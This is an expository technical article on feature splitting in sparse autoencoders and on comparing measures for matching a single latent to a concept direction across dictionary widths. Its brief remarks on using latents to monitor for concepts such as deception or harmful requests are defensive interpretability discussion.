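# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and the match between one latent and a concept

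## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary width and concept directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers train these networks to find out which properties of a text the model represents, because many entries respond to something a person can name, such as a particular bridge or an error in computer code. They choose how many entries the dictionary has, and this choice affects what the entries stand for. Feature splitting often occurs in a larger dictionary, where several narrower entries replace one that stood for a broad concept. This complicates the search for the single entry that best matches a concept with labelled examples, such as positive sentiment or harmfulness.

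### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Most of the autoencoders discussed here work on the residual stream, which is the running sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the blocks up to that layer. A typical activation vector contains 2,304 numbers, as in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

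Interpreting neurons, the individual units inside a layer, one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties the model is thought to represent) than it has neurons, and each feature lies along its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions overlap, and a single neuron contributes to many of them.

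Overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, reading along the other two directions gives negative numbers, and replacing these with zero recovers the right answer. If all three are present equally, they cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present. Shi and colleagues also point out that a mixed neuron does not prove superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. With or without superposition, one therefore has to look for directions rather than individual neurons.

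### The autoencoder's equations

Write $x$ for the activation vector, with $d$ numbers, and $M$ for the number of dictionary entries. The encoder turns $x$ into a list $z$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i .$$

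*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the report on a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, calls the dictionary entries "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model is supposed to have. A latent may not correspond to a feature, so the match has to be checked.

Each latent has two vectors of length $d$. The first is its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The encoder takes the dot product of this row with $x$, adds a bias and applies $\sigma$ to get the latent's activation $z_i$. The second is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder direction $d_i$, which the latent scales by $z_i$ and adds to the reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues initialize the two vectors to point in the same direction, then allow training to change their directions independently. With 2,304 numbers in the activation vector and 16,384 latents, each matrix has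 about 37.7 million entries.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases over a very large sample of activation vectors, 8 billion of them in the case of Bricken and colleagues, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S(z)$ is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without some pressure toward sparsity, a dictionary much wider than the activation vector could copy its input, and the latents would mean nothing. The decoder directions need a fixed length, or the penalty must take their length into account. Otherwise training can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate.

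The main variants differ in the activation function $\sigma$ and the sparsity penalty $S$. The oldest uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations. TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ largest entries on each input, set the rest to zero and need no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a positive threshold for each latent, leave values above it unchanged and set the others to zero. Their usual penalty is the number of active latents.

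The L1 penalty biases activations downward because it falls whenever they get smaller, even if the same latents stay active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give this as one reason for preferring TopK. Another is that the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly and can hold it fixed while changing the size of the dictionary, which makes dictionaries easier to compare. With an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ must be retuned to do this. The standard JumpReLU penalty has the same problem, which McDougall and colleagues address by penalising the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target.

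### Width and L0

The width of a dictionary, $M$, is the number of latents it has. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on a single token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for single layers have from about 16,000 to about a million latents, with targets between 10 and 150 for L0, the average number of latents active on a token. L0 is very small relative to these widths. In all three of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which is less than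 one in 100,000 at the largest width.

A dictionary's nominal width can overstate how many latents a search has to choose from, because some latents stop activating during training and never recover. About 65 percent of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-latent dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with roughly 2 percent in their 1-million-latent dictionary. Gao and colleagues changed the starting values and added a training term aimed at dead latents, which reduced the share to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million, so their dictionary has more live latents at about half the nominal width.

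The experimenter has to choose the dictionary width $M$ without knowing how many features the trained network has. Reconstruction error can't identify the right width, since it generally falls as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input reconstructs everything perfectly because some latent lies right next to every possible activation vector. Such a dictionary has no interesting structure. As the dictionary widens toward this limit, the latents at some point stop being useful units, and that point may well depend on what one wants to use them for.

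### Two concept directions

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. Researchers can also find a concept's direction using labeled examples. They collect examples with the concept ($y=1$) and without it ($y=0$), record the activation vector for each, and compute a direction that separates the two groups. There are two common ways to compute this direction.

The first is the difference of means,

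$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average activation vector of the examples with the concept and $\mu_0$ that of the examples without it. The second is a logistic probe, a classifier of the form

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}x+b)}},$$

fitted so that its probabilities agree with the labels as well as possible. Its weight vector $w$ is the concept direction.

The difference of means and the linear probe have the same direction in simple cases, but they differ when the coordinates of the activation vector vary together. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and a concept raises the average of the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The difference of means is then $(1, 0)$. Suppose also that among examples with the concept, and among those without it, each coordinate has variance 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier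 for bell-shaped groups with a common covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which here is $(1, -0.8)$. The concept doesn't affect the second coordinate, but that coordinate varies with the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second cancels some of that noise. This raises the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it, from 0.76 to 0.88. The cosine between the two directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0.78, so a latent whose decoder direction matched the difference of means exactly would have a cosine of only 0.78 with the probe.

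Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, treat this as a defect of logistic regression. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature that also varies in the data lies along a direction not perpendicular to it, the fitted weights tilt away from the truth direction, which avoids interference from the other feature. They prove that with unlimited data and equal covariance in both groups, the logistic direction is exactly $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. Real probes differ from this because an activation vector often has more coordinates than there are labelled examples, and the fitted direction then depends on how strongly the fit penalises large weights.

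In current models the gap is large. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, computed a whole family of directions between the two extremes,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. (This $\lambda$ controls how far the covariance counts, and has no connection with the sparsity weight above.) A small $\lambda$ gives something like a probe and a very large one gives the difference of means. The best members of the family for detection reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, and the plain difference of means 0.60 to 0.89. They used this closed formula throughout and trained no logistic probes, so the numbers carry over to ordinary probes only roughly.

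These results favour the probe for detection, but the ranking changed when Sadeghi and Becker added the directions to the activations to push the model towards the concept. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of means did, at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. For sentiment, the two were about equal. Marks and Tegmark had found something similar in LLaMA-2-13B with directions computed from statements about cities. Adding the difference of means took the model 77 percent of the way from treating false statements as false to treating them as true, while adding the logistic direction took it 13 percent. In the 70B model the figures were 58 and 55 percent, so the size of the advantage varies between models.

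The difference of means also seems to be the steadier estimate. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split the labelled data in half, computed the direction on each half and compared the two. For one model on English text, agreement between the halves was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for the probe weights. The experimenters did not choose the layer for the probe's stability, and a different penalty on the weights might have improved it. Still, if two halves of one data set give probe directions that far apart, a latent very close to one cannot be very close to the other.

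There is no single concept direction for a latent to match. A probe's weights are used to read the concept from the activation vector, while the difference of means describes how the vector changes when the concept is present. A latent also has separate directions for reading and writing, given by its encoder row and its decoder direction. Neither method of finding a concept direction corrects for a badly chosen data set. If the positive reviews in a collection are also the long ones, both directions will partly reflect length.

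### The closest latent at each width

The question is which latent at each width is closest to the concept direction, and which width contains the closest latent overall.

A wider dictionary offers more candidate latents, but the larger number alone does little to improve the best match to a concept. Among random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best cosine with a fixed target is about 0.08 with 16,384 candidates and about 0.10 with a million. If a wide dictionary does better than a narrow one, it must be because training has placed a latent closer to the concept's direction. Ordinarily, each width is trained from scratch and all the latents adapt to one another, so the broad latent that matched the concept in a dictionary of 16,000 may have no counterpart in a dictionary of a million. A concept too rare to have its own latent in the small dictionary may also get one in the large dictionary.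 Templeton and colleagues report a systematic relationship between how frequent a concept is and how large a dictionary has to be before it contains a latent for it.

The practical interest lies mostly in monitoring. Bricken and colleagues list watching a network for the activation of one specific feature among the uses of a good decomposition, and Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and dangerous content such as the production of bioweapons. A monitor built on one latent is cheap. With a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder it needs a single row of the encoder, which means one dot product, a bias and a threshold for each token. (A TopK autoencoder is less convenient, because whether a latent is active there depends on how large all the others are.)

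Someone with enough labels to compute a concept direction could monitor with the probe alone, without the autoencoder. However, the latent is learned from a huge unlabelled sample of text, so it does not depend on the quirks of one labelled collection. One can also read the texts on which the latent is most active to see what else activates it.

All this depends on the latent covering about the same range of inputs as the concept. Templeton and colleagues show a latent for monuments and popular tourist attractions from a dictionary of 1 million latents, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge from a dictionary of 34 million. The bridge latent is far too narrow to detect landmarks in general, while using the landmark latent to detect the bridge would produce false alarms on cathedrals. Similarly, a latent used to detect harmful requests would miss cases if it were too narrow and flag harmless text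 if it were too broad.

Users of public dictionaries already have to make this choice. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the page accompanying the autoencoders for one of the Gemma 3 models, generally recommends widths of 64k or 256k and the middle band of L0, 30 to 60. It notes that the best L0 may vary with the use, and suggests browsing the latents to get a qualitative sense of what each width contains.

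## How a single latent is matched to a concept

A latent can resemble a concept in its direction or in the examples on which it is active. In trained dictionaries, a latent that resembles a concept in one of these ways often resembles it in the other, but not always. Two researchers searching the same dictionary for the same concept could therefore pick different latents if one compares directions and the other compares examples.

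### Comparing directions

Write $v$ for the concept direction and $e_i$ for the encoder direction of latent $i$, meaning its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The two directional measures are

$$\cos(v, d_i) = \frac{v \cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}, \qquad \cos(v, e_i) = \frac{v \cdot e_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}.$$

The dictionary's match is the highest cosine among its latents. The cosine's sign matters because a latent's activation is never negative. A latent with a cosine of −0.8 moves the reconstruction away from the concept whenever it is active, so it probably detects the opposite, such as negative sentiment when $v$ points towards positive sentiment.

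The decoder cosine measures how closely the vector that a latent adds to the reconstruction lines up with the concept, so it is naturally computed with the difference of means. The encoder cosine measures how similarly the latent and the probe weight the coordinates, so it is computed with the probe weights. Pairing the decoder with the probe weights, or the encoder with the difference of means, can lower the cosine because the two concept directions differ, which has little to do with the latent.

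Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, matched latents across autoencoders of different widths by decoder cosine, because it needs only the weights and reflects what the latent does to the reconstruction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained a logistic probe in Gemma 2 2B for each letter a word can start with, then took the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine with the probe. For each letter, one latent, or at most a couple, had a much higher cosine than the rest.

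Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that the encoder direction does not reliably show what a latent represents. Activation vectors cluster around a common mean direction, so a latent whose encoder direction was close to that mean would be active on nearly every input. The sparsity pressure prevents this, and training therefore leaves encoder directions almost perpendicular to the mean. On this view, the encoder determines when a latent is active, but its meaning comes from the decoder. The objection is weaker when the encoder direction is compared with the weights of a logistic probe, because those weights also define a boundary and need not point along the concept.

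Neither cosine accounts for how strongly a latent activates. Chanin and colleagues describe a latent for the word "short" that a search by cosine would miss, because its cosine with the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main "S" latent's. But on that word it activates about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction.

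### Comparing activity with labels

The other approach treats the latent as a detector and compares it with the labels. Count a latent as active when $z_i > 0$. Let TP be the number of examples with the concept on which it is active, FP the number without the concept on which it is active, and FN the number with the concept on which it is inactive. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

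*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) ranks individual latents by their F1 for a concept. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

AUROC uses the size of the activation as well. For a random example $x^{+}$ with the concept and a random example $x^{-}$ without it,

$$\text{AUROC}_i = P\big(z_i(x^{+}) > z_i(x^{-})\big) + \tfrac12\,P\big(z_i(x^{+}) = z_i(x^{-})\big).$$

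The second term matters more for latents than for ordinary classifiers because a sparse latent is exactly zero on most inputs, so ties are common. If a latent has only two values, on and off, its AUROC is $(1 + \text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate})/2$, where the false-alarm rate is the share of concept-free examples on which the latent is active.

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common the concept is. For example, an on-or-off latent that is active on 80 percent of the examples with a concept and 5 percent of those without it has an AUROC of 0.875 regardless of the mix. Its F1 is 0.86 if half the examples have the concept, but only 0.24 if one in a hundred does, because false alarms then outnumber correct detections by about six to one. Harmful requests would usually be about as rare as in the second case, so a good F1 on a balanced test set may overstate how well a monitor for them would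 work in use.

### Probing with a single latent

In $k$-sparse probing, a logistic classifier is trained on only the $k$ most informative latents. With $k=1$, this measures how well a single latent matches a concept. There are several ways to pick that latent.

Chanin and colleagues first train a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, which drives most of them to zero, and keep the latent with the highest positive weight. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank latents by the difference between their average activations on the two groups,

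$$\left|\;\overline{z_i}^{\,(y=1)} - \overline{z_i}^{\,(y=0)}\;\right| .$$

The most thorough way is to fit a separate one-latent classifier to every latent and keep the one with the lowest loss. *SPARC* (2025), which follows Gao and colleagues here, does this for 432 image labels:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log p_i + (1-y)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w z_i + b)}} .$$

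Once the latent is fixed, the classifier adds little beyond a choice of threshold. When $w$ is positive, its output increases with $z_i$, so it ranks examples exactly as the latent does and has the same AUROC. But it may count only activations above some positive value as detections, which can raise the F1 of a latent that is often weakly active on unrelated text.

The choice of ranking can matter more. Suppose one latent has an activation of 50 on 20% of the examples with the concept, another has an activation of 5 on 90% of them, and neither is active on examples without the concept. The differences in average activation are 10 and 4.5, so Kantamneni and colleagues' ranking puts the first latent on top, although its AUROC is 0.60 and the other's is 0.95. This does little harm to their probes, which use 16 or 128 latents. It would do more harm at $k=1$, which is still used. *Beyond SAEs*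 (2026) scores dictionaries by their top one or top five latents on the 113 language tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

For first letters, Chanin and colleagues got nearly identical F1 scores whether they picked the latent by encoder cosine or by probing with $k=1$. They expect any reasonable method to find the same latent when one is so clearly aligned with the probe. Their result gives less assurance about concepts such as harmfulness, where there may be no clearly aligned latent.

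### Why direction and activity can disagree

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity of direction and similarity of activity do not constrain each other. For latents $j$ and $k$ with decoder directions of length 1, they define

$$s_{\text{dec}} = d_j \cdot d_k, \qquad \rho_{\text{act}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}},$$

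where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The activation similarity $\rho_{\text{act}}$ is 0 if the two latents are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

The definitions also apply to a concept if the label $y$ replaces $z_k$ and the concept direction, scaled to length 1, replaces $d_k$. For an on-or-off latent, $\rho_{\text{act}}$ is then the geometric mean of precision and recall, which is similar to F1.

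The proof consists of two small examples. In the first, every activation vector is a multiple $r$ of a single direction $g$. One latent is active when $r$ is positive but no more than 2, another is active when $r$ is above 2, and both have $g$ as their decoder direction. Together they reconstruct every vector exactly. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they are never active together. If $g$ stood for anger and $r$ for its intensity, both latents would match the direction perfectly, but the first would be inactive on all the furious texts and the second on all the mildly annoyed ones.

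In the second example, every activation vector is $r(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. Both latents have activation $r$, but one has decoder direction $g_1$ and the other has $g_2$. They are always active together, and their decoder cosine is 0. If $r$ is positive exactly when some concept is present, either latent detects the concept with an F1 of 1. But the concept direction lies halfway between $g_1$ and $g_2$, so each latent's cosine with it is only about 0.71.

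In real dictionaries, the similarity between two latents' decoder directions sometimes predicts how similarly they activate. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, both trained on the small language model GPT-2. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 percent of the variation in activation similarity. This finding doesn't cover pairs below 0.5, where the best latent for a concept may well fall.

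Zhang and Wang found a pair of latents that behaves more like the first example, in a dictionary of about 65,000 latents trained on the model Pythia-160M. One latent is active on "the", the other on possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity between their decoder directions is 0.74, and between their encoder directions it is 0.21. In the test text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Across the dictionaries Zhang and Wang studied, 21.5 percent of pairs with similar decoder directions were active at largely separate positions.

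The two results are compatible. Leask and colleagues compared latents from different dictionaries, each of which had to represent the same text. Zhang and Wang compared latents within one dictionary, where two latents with the same direction and activity would be redundant, and sparsity pressure discourages such pairs. A search for the best latent also takes place within one dictionary, so it can find several latents with similar cosines to the concept direction, each active on a different part of the concept. Feature splitting can produce such groups, and it affects cosine and F1 by different amounts.

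### Similarity of causal effect

Suvorikova and colleagues' third measure compares what two latents do to the model's output. Let $F$ be the rest of the model, which turns the activation vector into output scores. Removing latent $j$'s contribution changes the output by

$$\delta_j(x) = F(x - z_j d_j) - F(x),$$

and the causal similarity of two latents is

$$s_{\text{caus}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta_j \cdot \delta_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta_k\rVert^2}} .$$

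If the contributions are small and the rest of the model acts on them like a fixed matrix $J$, this splits into two factors:

$$s_{\text{caus}} \approx \rho_{\text{act}} \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k).$$

The first factor in causal similarity is activation similarity, so two latents that are never active together have a causal similarity of zero. The second is the cosine between the decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them, which can differ greatly from the original cosine. For example, suppose two decoder directions share a large component that the later layers ignore, and each also has a component a tenth that size, with opposite signs, that affects the output. Their decoder cosine is 0.98, but their effects are exactly opposite. Two perpendicular decoder directions can also have the same effect as each other.

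Zhang and Wang instead measured effects by adding each of their two directions, at equal strength, in places where neither latent was active. The resulting changes in output had a cosine of 0.94, so the two directions affect the model in nearly the same way. Under Suvorikova and colleagues' definition, the same pair would score close to zero because the latents are so rarely active together. Zhang and Wang's measure is more useful for steering the model with a latent, and Suvorikova and colleagues' is more useful for finding which latent the model relies on for a given text.

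One can test the match causally by removing the concept direction's component from the activation vector and comparing the change in output with the change from removing the latent. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high decoder cosine between latents in different layers does not show that one changes the other, so causal claims need a test of this kind. The test takes much more compute, because the model has to run again with each change. It also needs a suitable layer and a task in which the concept affects the answer. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, removing latents at the word itself had little effect after layer 17, because the model had already copied the first letter to the position where it gives its answer.

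### How good a match chance produces

Extra latents alone raise the best cosine very little because a random direction usually has a small cosine with a fixed concept direction. In $d$ dimensions, this cosine averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, as *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives. With 2,304 dimensions, the typical size is 1/48, or about 0.021.

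For large $d$ the cosine follows a bell curve almost exactly, and the probability that it exceeds $t$ times its typical size falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $M$ random directions, about one exceeds this level when $M e^{-t^2/2} = 1$, which gives $t = \sqrt{2\ln M}$ and

$$\text{best cosine by chance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}} .$$

With $d = 2{,}304$, this is 0.092 for 16,384 latents and 0.110 for 1,048,576. These values are slightly higher than the actual averages given earlier, about 0.08 and 0.10. Making the dictionary 64 times wider therefore adds about 0.02. Chance cannot explain a cosine of 0.3, because reaching it would take more than $10^{45}$ random candidates.

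Latents are not random directions. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that pairs of trained decoder directions are slightly more likely to have a high cosine than random pairs. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) adds that activation vectors occupy only part of the space, and that decoder directions lie in that part while a random direction is nearly perpendicular to it. A concept direction computed from activation vectors lies there too. If decoder and concept directions effectively ranged over 200 dimensions instead of 2,304, the formula would give a chance level of 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.37 for 1,048,576. These values are far from negligible, but the larger is still only 1.2 times the smaller, and that ratio is the same for any number of dimensions. A more realistic baseline is the cosine of the concept direction with other live latents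 in the same dictionary. This is similar to the control in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, which swaps in the directions of 20 such latents.

When few examples are labelled, a latent unrelated to the concept can get a high F1 by chance. Suppose there are 20 labelled examples, half with the concept, and 50 unrelated latents, each active on 10 of the 20. Such a latent reaches an F1 of 0.8 or more if at least 8 of its 10 active examples have the concept, which has a probability of 1.2 percent. If the 50 latents are independent, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one reaches 0.8. With 1,000 examples and the same proportions, the best of the 50 would typically score only about 0.54.

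Here too, the risk that a latent reaches a high F1 by luck depends mostly on the number of labels and the L0, and less on the dictionary's width. A dictionary with an L0 of 100 on these examples can have at most 200 latents that are active on at least half of them, however wide it is. Extra latents at the same L0 must be active less often on average, and a latent that is active on only one or two examples can't reach a high F1 by luck.

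Having too few labels tends to inflate the F1 of the best-scoring latent and to lower the cosine, because the estimated concept direction is noisier. In the split-half comparison mentioned earlier, two estimates of the difference of means had a cosine of 0.858 with each other. If their errors were independent and equally large, a latent exactly along the true direction would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.858} = 0.93$ with either estimate. The two estimates of the probe weights had a cosine of only 0.516, so under the same assumptions the ceiling would be about 0.72.

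### Conditions for comparing widths

A fair comparison of dictionaries varies only their width. The dictionaries should come from the same layer of the same model and share an activation function and training text, and the experimenter should test them on the same labelled examples. The experimenter also has to read the activations at the same position in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token of each example, which can miss a latent that is active on the word "awful" in the middle of a review.

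L0 is the easiest condition to break. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in dictionaries with a high L0. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose probes use many latents, found that L0 affected performance more than width did. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), one dictionary has 32,768 latents with 64 active at once, and another has 131,072 with 128 active. The median cosine between the latents that best match different two-letter word beginnings is 0.14 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The difference could come from the width, the number of active latents, or both.

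Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries come closer to a clean comparison. All eight use the same layer, training text and sparsity penalty. L0 stays between 42.4 and 43.9 in the six largest, which have 3,072 to 98,304 latents, but drops to 35.2 and 39.5 in the two smallest. A drawback of holding L0 fixed is that the best L0 may depend on the width. The alternative is to train dictionaries with several values of L0 at each width and compare the best ones, with the same number of tries per width so that none has an advantage.

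Researchers should choose the latent and the dictionary width on one part of the labelled data and score the latent on another, because scores are inflated on the examples used to make the choice. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that picking the best of many dictionaries by test score could make autoencoders appear to beat ordinary probes when they do not. They make such choices on validation data and report results on separate test examples, at least 100 for each task. Repeating the selection with an untrained dictionary of the same width is a further check on whether a high score is due to luck.

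Finally, each width needs several dictionaries trained from different random starting values (seeds). Suvorikova and colleagues trained five small dictionaries on identical data and measured how much their latents differed between dictionaries, comparing texts about animals with texts about families. The standard error from the choice of seed was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents. This ratio may not carry over, because their model was tiny and they did not measure how well a latent matches a concept. But with a single dictionary at each width, more labelled examples cannot show whether a small difference in match comes from the width or from the seed.

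## What happens to a latent as the dictionary grows

Researchers observe feature splitting by comparing a narrow dictionary with a wider one. They usually train each dictionary from scratch, so no latent literally splits. The best-known cases come from Bricken and colleagues, who compared individual latents across dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for a one-layer language model.

### Base64 strings in a one-layer model

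Base64 encodes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents has one base64 latent, which Bricken and colleagues label A/0/45. It seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 has three base64 latents, which together cover about the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

One of the three latents at width 4,096 is active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both raise the probability of nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token ("8" and "9" in a row become "89"), so one digit token never directly follows another. Knowing that the current token is a digit therefore helps to predict the next one, even in a random string.

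The remaining latent followed no obvious rule. The clue was that it is especially active on the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the strings on which each of the three latents was most active. Four base64 characters encode three characters of text, so a string decodes sensibly only from the right starting point, and they chose the stretch that gave the most printable characters. The top examples for the unexplained latent contained stretches that decoded to ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit latents did. This evidence covers only the strings on which the latents are most active, so it doesn't show what the ASCII latent does at weaker activations.

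The narrowest of these dictionaries is the best one for detecting base64 with a single latent. At a width of 4,096, each of the three candidate latents misses a large part of the concept, although each represents something real about it. No labelled data set would have led to the ASCII latent, because nobody had thought to look for a distinction between encoded text and other encoded data.

### Mathematics, physics and single words

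For technical writing, Bricken and colleagues needed a way to decide which latents in different dictionaries belong together. They compared the latents' activations, but only on part of the text. Let $A_j$ be the set of tokens on which latent $j$ is active, and let $\cos_{A_j}$ be the cosine between two latents' activations on those tokens alone. The masked cosine is then

$$s_{jk} = \max\big(\cos_{A_j}(z_j, z_k),\; \cos_{A_k}(z_j, z_k)\big).$$

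Masking limits the comparison to tokens where the narrow latent is active, which makes it possible to recognise that latent as part of a broad one. Suppose two latents are each either on or off, and the broad one is active on all of the narrow one's tokens and on eleven times as many tokens in total. The cosine between their activations is $1/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.30, over the whole text, but 1 on the narrow latent's tokens. Bricken and colleagues linked two latents if the masked cosine was above about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to draw.

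The dictionary of 512 latents has three latents for words in different kinds of technical text. One is most active on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of general mathematical words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". These three are linked to more specific latents in the wider dictionaries. The dictionary of 16,384 latents has one for "the" in machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely; one for abstract algebra and topology, which makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely; and one for gravitation and field theory, which makes "gauge" and "Lagrangian" more likely. Other latents distinguish "the" from "a", since slightly different nouns follow the two articles.

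Some latents are linked to several latents in the next wider dictionary, which is splitting. But some latents in the wider dictionary are also linked to more than one latent in the narrower one, so the links do not form a tree. In these cases, parts of the coarser latents have merged into one finer latent. A search that starts from a broad latent and collects everything linked to it in a wider dictionary can therefore pick up latents that belong partly to another concept.

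Splitting also explains why many latents in very narrow dictionaries are strongly active on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" that begins a word, and on nothing else. These latents had looked like a fault, because the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" more directly, without using this layer. By reading examples rather than comparing cosine similarity, Bricken and colleagues found that wider dictionaries have many latents for "P", each active in a different context and with a different effect on the next token. About a hundred such latents respond to "the". Narrow dictionaries tend to have some latents for tokens and others for contexts, while wide ones have latents for a particular token in a particular context.

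### San Francisco and the effect on the match

Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is much closer than a one-layer model to the models people want to monitor. Their dictionary of 1 million latents has one latent for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million has two, and the dictionary of 34 million has eleven. These latents have similar decoder directions and related meanings. In the largest dictionary, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are somewhat further away.

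The damage this does to a single-latent match depends heavily on the measure, as a simplified family shows. Suppose $n$ latents replace one broad latent. Each is active on an equal share of the broad latent's cases and on nothing else, and any two of their decoder directions have a cosine of $c$. If the concept direction is the average of the $n$ directions, every member of the family has

$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

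With $c = 0.5$, a split into two lowers the best cosine from 1 to 0.87 and the best F1 from 1 to 0.67. A split into eleven lowers them to 0.74 and 0.17. Judged by cosine, the best of the eleven would still look like a good match to San Francisco, although it would miss ten mentions out of eleven. The members of real families overlap and differ in size, so the largest member may have a higher F1 than the formula predicts.

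### How often a concept occurs

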